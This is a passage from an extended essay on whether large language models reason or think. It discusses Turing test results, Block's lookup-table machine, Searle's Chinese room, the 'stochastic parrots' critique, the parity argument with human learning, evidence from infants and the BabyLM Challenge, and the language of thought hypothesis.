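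The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the messages, and some of their most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something that an AI would know. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, or more exactly how well it fits the interrogator's expectations of people. That would explain how GPT-4.5 could be judged human more often than real people were. It also means that passing reveals little about reasoning, since a model that showed it could prove a difficult theorem would hurt its chances of passing.

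Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got a very different result. They set no time limit, and 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. They also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, in which only 16 of 37 interrogators were right. They suspect that models passed elsewhere because the games were short. However, they found no significant effect of game length on accuracy, and models still passed in the 15-minute games. The choice of model and the prompt seem at least as likely to explain the difference, since their prompt asked for formal language and Jones and Bergen's asked for slang.

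### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass every such test, even with expert interrogators and hard questions, and still not think. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. When the interrogator types a greeting, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that greeting and prints the next line. When the interrogator answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as well as its programmers could, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking when they wrote the conversations.

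Block was arguing against the view that being intelligent just means being disposed to respond sensibly. If he is right about the machine, two systems can give the same outputs to every possible question even though only one of them thinks. Whether a reply shows thought then depends partly on the process that produced it. The table fails even Buckner's lenient standard of inference, because it consists entirely of memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

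Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of just 100 tokens, about a paragraph, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (10^4.699)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most possible 100-token texts are gibberish, which the programmers could leave out. But if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ texts would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even with two tokens at each position, there would be about 10³⁰ texts.

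Block knew this, but his argument only requires the machine to be conceivable. For a physical machine, a good conversation is still evidence about how it works. If it can talk sensibly and at length about almost anything, it has to be producing its replies by some means other than looking them up in a complete table, though those means might still fall well short of thinking.

### How much a model can memorise

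A language model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few for a table with even 10³⁰ entries. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues measured how much of this space a model can use for memorising. They trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a network could predict a string only by having stored it. The networks could store about 3.6 bits per weight. Networks trained on ordinary text memorised until they were full. Given still more text, they retained less about particular passages and began to generalise.

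The largest of these networks had about 1.5 billion weights. If the same rate holds for a model with a trillion weights, it could store 3.6 trillion bits. That is about a third of a bit for each token in a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Even with a good model's predictions, identifying each token of ordinary prose typically takes two or three more bits. The trillion-weight model could not have memorised most of its training text, let alone every possible conversation.

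Models memorise some passages word for word, but they also write text that appears nowhere in their training data, as Millière and Buckner point out. A careful sceptic therefore claims only that models interpolate between memorised examples, doing well on problems that resemble the training text and failing on ones that don't. Limits on how much a model can store don't rule this out, and settling the question requires experiments that separate recall from reasoning.

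Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a study of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Early on, the network got every sum in its training set right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. With much more training, it developed a general procedure, got the new sums right as well, and lost what it had memorised. Its answers to the training sums were the same before and after, so testing it only on those sums would not have revealed the change.

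### The Chinese room

Block's machine fails because it only looks up its responses, so a machine that used a better process might succeed. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that no program could be enough for understanding, whatever process it used.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of characters, and he matches them by shape and passes out the characters the rules specify. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand a word. Searle also distinguished simulating something from duplicating it. A computer can simulate a storm without getting anyone wet, so he saw no reason to expect that a computer simulating understanding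 would understand.

The storm example supports Searle, but other examples support the opposite conclusion. A phone that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning depends on whether reasoning is more like a storm or more like addition. Several of the standards of inference described earlier make reasoning look more like addition, because they define inference by the kind of step that leads from one state to another. But they also require the states to be thoughts about something, and Searle argues that the symbols in the room are not about anything as far as the man is concerned.

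According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, as a neuron is one part of a brain, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that any understanding produced by processes inside the man's head would have to be his, which a defender of the systems reply can deny. The man could discuss Chinese poetry in Chinese but be unable to say in English what the discussion was about, and it is far from obvious how to describe such a person. Intuition is also a poor guide to a process on this scale. Running a model with 27 billion weights takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A man who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 1,700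 years to produce one token. People who imagine the room probably picture a clerk with a thick phrase book, which is closer to Block's table than to a language model.

### Whether text alone can supply meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects the form to something outside language. A model trained only on text gets only form, so in their view it has no way to learn meaning.

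Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people on separate islands who chat by telegraph cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to pass for one of them in small talk. Then one islander invents a catapult and starts discussing it. The octopus has never seen a catapult or anything a catapult could throw, so Bender and Koller expect it to be lost. A current language model would very likely give reasonable advice about a catapult, because people have written a lot about catapults. That doesn't refute their argument, because text is only form, however much of it a model learns from.

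A better reply is that words can inherit their reference. People today know Aristotle only through words, but they can refer to him because their use of his name traces back through other speakers to people who knew him. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a proposal by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's words could have meaning in a similar way if the model is part of the linguistic community. They make a related point about a model's internal states. Cats help to cause text about cats, and that text helps to cause the model's internal states.

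Inherited reference shows that a speaker can talk about things she has had no direct contact with, but it is less clear that a model belongs to the community of speakers. A parrot that picks up the word "Aristotle" is not talking about Aristotle, and the usual explanation is that it doesn't intend to use the name as people do. This brings back the question of whether models have intentions. The argument from form also applies less directly to the many current models trained on images as well as text.

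Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this criticism its best-known slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the criticism is that a model joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to their meaning.

The most promising answer to the charge comes from conceptual role theories, which hold that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. Someone who understands "aunt" knows that an aunt can be a parent's sister, that a man can't be one and that an aunt may be younger than her niece. A system that reliably made such connections would have much of the meaning, even if it had learned them from text. This account works better for "aunt" and "prime number" than for "itchy". It is also incomplete. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that different sets of things can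 stand in the same pattern of relations, so the pattern alone doesn't determine which set the concepts are about, though inherited reference might.

A model might be able to reason even if its grasp of meaning is partial. A person can conclude that all dorps are blue without knowing what a dorp is, which shows that a thinker need not know what every word in an argument refers to. It doesn't show that someone could reason without understanding any meaning, because the person still understands "all" and "blue".

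### "Just predicting the next token"

Critics often add that a model is just predicting the next token. Millière and Buckner argue that this commits the redescription fallacy, because it ignores post-training and treats a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people's ancestors leave descendants, but that doesn't fully describe what a person is doing when they play chess. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise argue that inferring a lack of cognition from a simple training objective rests on misconceptions about optimisation.

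Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street (2025) object to the word "just". According to the essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, they argue that a low-level explanation doesn't generally rule out higher-level ones, such as explanations in terms of beliefs, though "just" suggests that it does. Money is paper, metal and electronic records, but prices still explain what people buy. The essay adds that "next-token prediction" describes all language models equally well, so it can't explain why GPT-2 wrote fluent but chaotic English while GPT-5 can write working code.

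It is fair, though, to say that Block's machine is just looking up strings, because the lookup fully explains how it arrives at its reply. "Predicting the next token" describes the kind of output a model gives, but not how the network arrives at it. The network might use a crude rule of thumb, something like inference, or different means for different problems. Concluding from the phrase that models don't reason is therefore a fallacy, though it may still be true that they don't.

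### How much human-sounding text counts for

A critic who stops saying that language models "just" imitate thought can still argue that human-sounding text can be weak evidence of human-like reasoning when a system has trained on human text. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that a system reasons in a human-like way, and then sees it write "wait, let me check that". To use invented numbers, the system might write such a line with probability 0.9 if it reasoned that way, and with probability 0.8 if it worked quite differently but had trained on human text. The observer should then move only from 50% to about 53%. If the system had never had any contact with human text, the probability of its writing such a line without human-like reasoning might be 0.001, and the observer should move to about 99.9%.

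A model's output is weaker evidence of thinking when the training text could have supplied it. Tone, slang and expressions of doubt are therefore weak evidence, while a correct answer to a problem that nobody has written about is much stronger evidence. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is an intermediate case. The model got the word "wait" from human text, but it used the word more often as training rewarded correct answers and not style, so rechecking may have helped it reach those answers.

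A stronger reply from defenders of models is that predicting the text of people who reason requires modelling their reasoning. Suppose a document contains "4,187 + 2,956 =" and the sum appears nowhere else. If the answer is a single token, a network that has learned only that a four-digit number comes next gives 7,143 a probability of about 1 in 9,000 and receives a penalty of 9.1, while a network that can add receives a penalty close to zero. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point about physics textbooks, whose next words are easier to predict with some grasp of physics. A network that reliably predicts the answers to new sums is working them out, so in such cases it is hard to distinguish simulating reasoning from duplicating it.

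The argument shows what a perfect predictor would need, which may be more than any actual network has learned. A network can greatly reduce its average penalty by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, and training may stop long before the harder patterns are worth learning. Predicting a person's conclusion also doesn't require reaching it the way the person did. The person may have spent an afternoon on a proof and published only the tidy version, so the network has to get from one line to the next in some other way.

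One network was trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, with no rules and no picture of the board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, researchers could read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors with an error rate of 1.7%, and the network did equally well in a quarter of the game that they had left out of its training. Learning to predict moves had led it to represent the board. But later work suggested that it used thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general ones, to compute its next move from that representation, which is probably not how a person plays Othello.

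## The argument that human thinking is also inference from experience

Critics often say that a language model merely recombines its training data. A common reply is that people do much the same with what they have seen, heard and read, and people obviously think. This reply is the parity argument. Written out in full, it has three premises:

1. Human thinking consists in combining and extending what experience has supplied.
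2. Language models combine and extend what their training text has supplied.
3. What makes the first of these thinking also makes the second thinking.

If all three are true, language models think. In this argument, "inference from experience" means any step from past experience to something new, including steps that would be mere association by the stricter standards described earlier.

A weaker version of the argument challenges only the critic's assumption that nothing can think if it works by recombining what it has taken in. A cook who plans a dinner from recipes she already knows is doing that, and she is thinking. One such case refutes the assumption, whatever the rest of human thinking is like. The critic can reply that the cook also does something else, such as imagining how the food will taste, but would then have to show that this is what makes her planning count as thought, and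 that models do nothing equivalent. The weaker version doesn't show that models think. Only the full argument could, and it depends heavily on the first premise.

### Why people might think by recombining experience

The philosopher David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that the mind's creative power consists only of "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing the materials" that the senses and experience provide. The idea of a golden mountain joins the ideas of gold and of a mountain. Hume thought that one idea calls up another because their objects resemble each other, occurred close together, or are cause and effect. Someone who has often felt heat near a flame comes to expect it when she sees one, out of habit and without any argument. Associationism is the theory that links like these explain most or all of thinking.

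Hume noticed an exception to his own theory. A man who has seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade if he saw the others in order. Hume thought the case too unusual to matter, but it points to a gap in the theory. The man has to be able to order colours by similarity, and that ability is not something he has seen. A mind also needs some tendency to link similar things before it can learn anything from experience.

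Still, infants learn a lot from statistical patterns. Nautilus describes a mid-1990s study by the psychologist Jenny Saffran and her colleagues on how babies find the boundaries between words when people speak without pauses. They played eight-month-olds two minutes of a made-up language whose syllables ran together, as in "bidakupadotigolabu". Inside the word "bidaku", "da" always came after "bi". At the end of a word, any of three other words could come next, each with a probability of about one in three. The infants later reacted differently to the words than to strings of syllables that crossed a boundary, so they had picked up the difference in probability.

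Predictive processing gives prediction a much larger role. According to this theory, the brain works mainly by predicting its inputs and correcting the errors. Suppose a woman picks up a milk carton that she believes is full (the numbers are invented):

1. Her brain predicts a weight of 1,000 grams.
2. The signals from her skin and muscles fit a weight of about 200 grams.
3. The prediction error is 200 − 1,000 = −800 grams.
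4. Her brain weights the error by how precise the signals are compared with the prediction, where precision is one divided by the variance. If the standard deviation is 100 grams for the signals and 200 grams for the prediction, the weight is (1/100²) / (1/100² + 1/200²) = 0.8.
5. The new estimate is 1,000 + 0.8 × (−800) = 360 grams, and further signals bring it closer to 200.

In the full theory, this happens at many levels at once. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives only the errors in return, so a large error about weight may lead the woman to conclude that someone has finished the milk. She can also get rid of an error by acting, because the theory treats a movement as a prediction of how it will feel, which the muscles then make true.

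This looks a lot like the pretraining of a language model. In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg reject the overall comparison between minds and models but accept that the two kinds of error correction are conceptually similar. The similarity is weaker once training ends. When a chatbot writes "check", it has no true next token to compare that word with, and its weights don't change, while the woman's brain keeps correcting its estimates all day.

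The psychologist Nick Chater also supports the first premise in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no hidden store of fully formed beliefs and motives, and that the brain improvises each thought as it is needed, using memories of earlier thoughts as precedents. Some of his evidence comes from reading experiments in which a computer tracks the reader's gaze and turns every letter outside a small window into an x. Readers believe they are seeing a full page of ordinary text. Chater thinks the impression of a rich inner world is an illusion of the same kind. But the experiments are about perception, and applying them to beliefs and motives requires a further argument. The precedents must also persist somehow between uses, so "improvised" can't mean that each thought starts from nothing.

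In *The Emergent Mind* (2025), Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland argue that human thought emerges from networks of neurons, none of which can think on its own. According to Science and Culture, they hold that language models rest on the same principles, with simple units, connections that change with learning, and knowledge spread across many units. This is a good answer to the claim that a system of simple parts can't think. It gives less support to the third premise, because people don't regard every network of neurons as thinking. They don't say that the human gut thinks, for example, though it has its own network of more than a hundred million neurons, which moves food along.

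Chandra Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry, goes further. On the podcast Mindscape, he argues that basic principles of human cognition result from learning by prediction, and that models arrive at similar principles because they learn that way too. He points to effects that psychologists documented in people long ago and that also appear in models. Both tend to recall the first and last words of a list better than the middle ones, and both struggle with sentences like "A man that a woman that a child knows loves ran". Sripada infers that similar mechanisms produce these effects in people and models. That may be right for some of them, but a model can attend directly to every word of a list in its prompt, so its trouble with the middle is unlikely to come from a fading memory.

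### Experience with and without a body

The first two premises seem parallel partly because "experience" and "training text" both name something a learner takes in, though human experience also includes what people do. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, which they spent in pairs in a round enclosure. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other along the same path in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that had walked later avoided a steep drop reliably. Their learning depended on the link between their own movements and what they saw, which a recording of the scene would have left out.

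People and models also predict different things. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* argues that even if prediction explained everything the brain does, people would still not be next-token predictors. They predict motor commands, sensations and the state of their own bodies, and evolution has shaped what they predict. If the body's water level falls below what the brain predicts, the person gets thirsty and looks for a drink. For a model, the only consequence of a wrong token is that training makes that token less likely. Science and Culture reports that Suri and McClelland concede a related point, writing that current AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own" and that the goals organising their behaviour belong largely to their designers.

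These differences are real, but it isn't clear that they decide whether something thinks. Many current models learn from images as well as text, and some learn by running a program and reading the error message, which is a modest form of action. When a mathematician works on prime numbers, any predictions her brain makes about her blood pressure don't matter to the proof. Anyone who thinks a body is necessary for thought would have to explain what it contributes to that proof. One possible answer is that her grasp of number grew out of handling and counting objects as a child. If so, her body matters because of what she learned through it, and how much of that a model can learn from text is an open question.

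### What infants know before they have learned much

The first premise is also doubtful if some of the material for thinking doesn't come from experience. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, argues that intelligence starts with a built-in capacity to model the world and choose actions, which lets people learn a lot from little information. He points out that mice have no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, yet can work out how to move objects to get what they want.

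Experiments with infants give some support to this view. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back like a drawbridge, with a box in its way. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped, which suggests that they expected solid things to stay solid and to keep existing out of sight. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed six- and nine-month-olds a hand that kept reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy in the old place than when it reached for the original toy in its new place. They seem to have expected a person to keep wanting the same thing.

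Some psychologists think that infants in the screen experiment looked longer because they preferred to watch more movement. The infants were also five months old, so they could have learned what to expect from looking at objects. Newly hatched chicks provide better evidence that some expectations are innate, because experimenters can control everything they have seen. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks with a whole red triangle as their companion. The chicks later preferred a triangle partly hidden behind a bar to one with the hidden part cut away, as though they took the partly hidden triangle to be complete.

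A defender of the parity argument can reply that language models don't start from nothing either, since their designers chose the layers and the attention mechanism before training began. But this reply changes the first premise to the claim that human thinking combines and extends what experience and evolution have supplied. That claim is much easier to accept, because almost anything a person can do comes from experience or evolution, and for the same reason we learn very little from it about what thinking is.

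### How much a child hears and how much a model reads

Felin and Holweg put the amount of speech that a child hears at about 20,000 words a day. By her tenth birthday, that comes to

20,000 × 365 × 10 = 73 million words

Other estimates differ severalfold. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 20 million to 70 million by age ten. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 words a day, or about 110 million by that age.

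DeepSeek states that it trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder gives a figure of 33 trillion for the larger one, V4-Pro. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 25 trillion words. The ratio is

25 trillion / 73 million ≈ 340,000

With the other estimates, it ranges from about 230,000 to 1.25 million. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would need 3.4 million years to hear as many words as V4-Pro trained on.

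Counting words leaves out everything a child sees and touches while people talk to her, so *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that the comparison may mislead. By one widely cited estimate, a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, one eye would send about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bits over ten years, assuming 13 waking hours a day. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens come to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits at four bytes per token, so by this measure the child has received more data than the model.

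But much of what the eye sends to the brain barely changes from one moment to the next, and visual data may do little to teach grammar. Children blind from birth also learn to talk, and they don't need trillions of words to make up for the missing visual data. The senses probably explain some of the gap, especially for knowledge of objects and places, but not all of it.

Evolution might explain some of the rest, since the child inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection. But she can't inherit anything like a corpus. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so all of it would fit in less than a gigabyte. It could contain a compact starting point, such as a tendency to look at faces or a good way of learning. That would help explain why a child needs so few words, but it would also mean that something in human thinking doesn't come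 from the person's own experience.

### What models learn from a child-sized corpus

Researchers can test how much the amount of training text matters by training models on about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept those limits for this year's round and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

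*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares leading models from the first three rounds with those from related experiments. Most of the models were tested on BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, like "the keys are lost" and "the keys is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people score about 90%. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million.

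These scores are good, but the training was less childlike than the word counts suggest. The best model learned partly by filling in missing words using the words on both sides, which a listener can't do while someone is still speaking. GPT-2, an older design that, like chatbots, predicts each word only from the words before it, scored 75% after training on 100 million words. Most of the models also went through their corpus three to ten times, and ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of training.

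The models did much worse on sentences of the kind linguists use to argue for innate grammar. To turn "the boy who is tired is waiting" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front and says "is the boy who is tired waiting?" Someone who went by word order and moved the first "is" would say "is the boy who tired is waiting?" Children make many mistakes with questions but very rarely this one. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports that models trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children preferred questions based on word order. Bazin and colleagues report that later models trained on up to 50 million words, about what a child has heard by age five, still did barely better than chance at forming questions.

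Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results don't refute the case for innate grammar, as some researchers have claimed they do, but don't prove it either. A model with a different design might learn more from the same words. They also found that models did about as well after training on Wikipedia as on speech to children, and take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. This inference is less secure, because children in some communities hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk.

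*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares how the two learn more directly. It uses parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to her age raised to a power, κ. If each word she hears counts equally at any age, κ is 1. Frank's estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

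Suppose a child has a 0.1% chance of saying "spoon" at 12 months. If κ were 1, her odds would double by 24 months, giving her a 0.2% chance. If κ is 10.6, her odds grow by a factor of 2^10.6, or about 1,550, giving her about a 61% chance. Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found values of κ close to 1, so the models' learning did not accelerate.

Children may learn words faster as they grow because their brains mature, or because the words they already know help them work out new ones. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may pick up "ibex" from a single trip to the zoo. Parents' reports also reflect how well a child can pronounce words, which might account for some of the acceleration. Frank's models were also small, and in-context learning usually appears in models trained on far more data.

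The evidence from small corpora makes it unlikely that children learn language the way today's models do, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that models think. Someone who needed a thousand lessons to learn chess would still be thinking when they played. Defenders of the parity argument can accept that models learn slowly and still argue that people and models use what they have learned in similar ways.

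### Theories that go beyond the data

Felin and Holweg object to that as well, arguing that people often form theories that go beyond their data, or even against it, and then use the theories to find new data. They follow the linguist Noam Chomsky, who described a child learning grammar as building a theory that treats much of the speech she hears as ill-formed. They also imagine a language model in 1633 trained on every text written by then. It would describe Galileo's view that the Earth goes around the Sun as a fringe belief, because thousands of years of texts contradict it.

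The example is a weaker objection than it seems. Most educated people in 1633 had read the same books the imagined model was trained on, and they gave the same answer. Galileo had also seen moons going around Jupiter through a telescope, which the model could not do. And a language model's output depends on its prompt, not just on which view is most common in its training text. If the prompt were part of a treatise by Copernicus, the model would tend to continue with arguments for his theory.

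Felin and Holweg's other main example, heavier-than-air flight, supports their point better. By 1900 many attempts had failed and there was little evidence that powered flight would work. The Wright brothers had a theory of what a flying machine needed, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about two hundred wing shapes. Their theory determined which data they collected. A model in pretraining doesn't select its data this way, since it learns from whatever its developers give it.

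Later training weakens this contrast. In reinforcement learning, a model such as R1-Zero learns from its own attempts, and it can be rewarded for attempts unlike most of its corpus. A model can therefore learn more than its corpus contains, so the second premise of the parity argument is incomplete. Developers still choose the problems and the reward, however, which leaves the model with much less control over what it learns than the Wrights had.

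### Whether seeing people as language models is a bias

Some people go further and say that human minds work like language models. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, calls this belief a bias. He suggests that people notice that models talk like humans and infer that humans must think like models. Familiar words such as "prompting" and "hallucination" may make the idea easier to adopt. Earlier generations similarly compared the mind to hydraulic machines and computers.

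Capraro is right that similar output doesn't mean a similar process. Human-sounding text is weak evidence of human-like reasoning for the same reasons. He grants that people also predict, imitate and recombine, and objects only to turning these partial similarities into a general account of the mind. He also distinguishes that account from predictive processing, which doesn't imply that understanding consists of generating text.

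Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has, and he proposes a questionnaire to measure it. He thinks people who use language models a lot may be more prone to the belief, but finds it equally plausible that technical knowledge protects them from it.

At least one cognitive scientist, Elan Barenholtz, defends the belief, but only for language. Replying to readers of his newsletter, he writes that people probably learn language by predicting the next token, and that human language is a language model that exists alongside a feeling, "animal" intelligence. Beyond the fact that models sound human, his main argument is that they show language contains enough structure to generate itself, which would be very surprising if people used some quite different mechanism. He adds that people take longer to process words that are harder to predict.

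A better reply than calling this a bias is that a method can be sufficient without being the one people use. Aeroplanes show that fixed wings and an engine are enough for flight, but birds fly by flapping theirs. When a reader raised the difference in training data, Barenholtz suggested that how a system gets its final settings may not matter. That could be true, but if models need hundreds of thousands of times more words than people do, that is at least some reason to suspect that people have a different mechanism.

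### How broadly to describe thinking

Each of these objections to the first premise has a possible reply, usually one that broadens the premise. "Experience" can include text, "supplied by experience" can include what evolution supplied, and "extending" can include inventing a theory that goes against the data. The broader description fits people and models equally well, but it also fits much that nobody calls thinking. The human immune system, for example, makes new antibodies by recombining segments of genes. It also keeps a lasting record of the germs it has encountered, which it can often use to fight new variants. It so combines and extends what experience has supplied, but it does not think. If the description is this broad, the third premise is false, because combining and extending is not what makes human thinking count as thinking.

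A defender could describe human thinking more narrowly, for example as association in Hume's sense, or as the constant correction of predictions about a body and its surroundings. Either description would exclude more of the cases that nobody counts as thought, but both are contested as accounts of human thinking. A narrower description may also fail to fit models. A chatbot with fixed weights does not correct predictions about its body, so if such correction were what made human thinking count as thinking, the parity argument would give a reason to deny that models think.

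A description in between may fit people and models but exclude the immune system. Buckner's standard for the lioness, the flexible use of past experience to interpret a new situation, is a plausible candidate. But showing that models meet it would require studying models, and pointing out that people meet it would not help. If those studies showed that models do meet it, the parity argument would be unnecessary. The weaker version of the argument avoids this problem because it needs no general description of human thinking. The cook recombines what she has learned, and she thinks, so the fact that models recombine their training data is not enough reason to deny that they think.

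## What remains unsettled about how people think

Psychologists know a good deal about how much people can hold in mind, how long an extra step takes them and which problems they tend to get wrong, but much less about what happens between hearing a problem and answering it. Another common reply to critics of language models, that nobody can say models think differently from humans because nobody knows how humans think, is therefore false if taken literally.

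### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full explanation of any information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it follows and how it represents information. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, which in a person are mostly neurons.

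Suppose a woman adds 47 and 38 in her head. At the computational level, she is working out a sum, and the right answer is 85. At the algorithmic level, she might add 7 and 8, carry the one and then add the tens, or she might add 40 to 47 and take away 2. Her answer doesn't show which method she used. At the implementational level, groups of neurons somehow represent the digits and any carried one.

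Researchers know most about the computational level, at least for short problems with a right answer. It is harder to say what someone is computing when she plans a holiday. At the implementational level, researchers understand in detail how a single neuron fires, and brain scans show which regions are more active during mental arithmetic, but nobody can say how neurons carry a digit from one column to the next. Even a complete map of the connections between neurons might not be enough to explain this. Biologists published the wiring of all 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, and they still can't explain everything the worm does.

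Most disputes about thinking concern the algorithmic level, because neither a right answer nor a brain scan directly reveals the procedure a person used. Similarly, engineers know what they trained a language model to do and can read its weights, but neither directly reveals the procedure the model uses.

### Limits, practice and speed

Any theory of human thinking has to fit some well-established facts, one of which is that working memory is small. In 1997 Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people coloured squares for a tenth of a second and showed them again about a second later, sometimes with one colour changed. People noticed the changes almost perfectly with up to three squares and did steadily worse from four upwards. Many other experiments suggest a limit of about four items, although a familiar group of letters such as "FBI" can count as one item.

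Reasoning also depends heavily on practice. In 1991 Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp asked people to check sums like "B + 3 = E", which most people do by counting through the alphabet. At first, each extra letter added nearly half a second to the response time. After twelve days of practice on the same sums, it added less than a tenth of a second, because people had memorized the answers. Given new letters, they slowed down again. The small network that learned clock arithmetic changed in the opposite direction, from remembering answers to using a general procedure.

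Extra steps usually make people slower. In 1966 Saul Sternberg gave people up to six digits to remember and asked whether another digit was among them. Each extra digit to remember added about 38 milliseconds to the response. That increase is well established, but we still don't know whether people check the remembered digits one at a time, as it seems to suggest. The psychologist James Townsend showed that a process that checks all the digits at once could produce the same times if it slows down when it has more to check.

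### Whether thoughts have parts like sentences

The longest-running dispute about how thinking proceeds is over the language of thought hypothesis, which says that thinking uses sentence-like inner representations built from reusable parts. These representations need not be in English or any other spoken language, so infants and animals could have them too.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument for the language of thought hypothesis in 1988. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, a property of thought called systematicity. This is easy to explain if both thoughts contain the same three parts in a different order, but harder if each thought is a pattern of activity spread over a neural network, since a network could have a pattern for one thought and none for the other. As Millière and Buckner describe it, Fodor and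 Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing a system of symbols. In the second case, the language of thought would be the right account at Marr's algorithmic level, and the network would only implement it.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, revived the hypothesis with newer evidence. They list six properties that language-like representations tend to have:

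- Separate parts. Someone can drop "square" from "that is a pink square object" and keep the rest, which is hard to do with a picture of a pink square.
- Roles that stay the same whatever fills them. The chaser is the same role whether the dog or the cat does the chasing.
- A structure that applies a predicate to a subject, so that the result is true or false.
- Logical operators such as "not", "and", "or" and "if".
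- Automatic use in inference, without help from ordinary language.
- Abstract content, such as "bottle" with no particular shape or colour.

Some of their best evidence comes from experiments on learning new concepts. People might learn from examples that a "wudsy" is the tallest object that is either blue or green. Piantadosi and colleagues taught people many concepts like this and compared how they learned with how several computer models did. Models that relied on similarity to earlier examples matched people poorly. Models with one logical operator matched them better, models with the full set of operators did better still, and the best also had built-in words like "all" and "some".

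In another experiment, French adults, French kindergarten children and Himba adults in southern Africa who had no formal schooling looked for the odd shape in a group. A model that stored each shape as a list of geometric properties matched their performance more closely than the neural networks the researchers tested did. People also seem to remember an object's features separately. They can forget a book's colour but still remember that it was open, or attach one object's colour to another.

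These experiments compared particular models, and a different network might do better. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept this, and also that the mind may contain images, associations and processes like those of neural networks alongside a language of thought. In a commentary on their article, Hartshorne and colleagues agree that people have language-like representations but argue that researchers can't study them apart from the graded, probabilistic processes that use them.

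In another commentary published with Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' paper, the philosopher David Pereplyotchik doubts that any result would count against the hypothesis. He asks whether finding that musical thought has only three of the six properties would refute the claim that they occur together. He also objects to using newly hatched chicks as evidence for the hypothesis, because evolution could have given them a ready-trained neural network, so their knowledge could be innate without being language-like.

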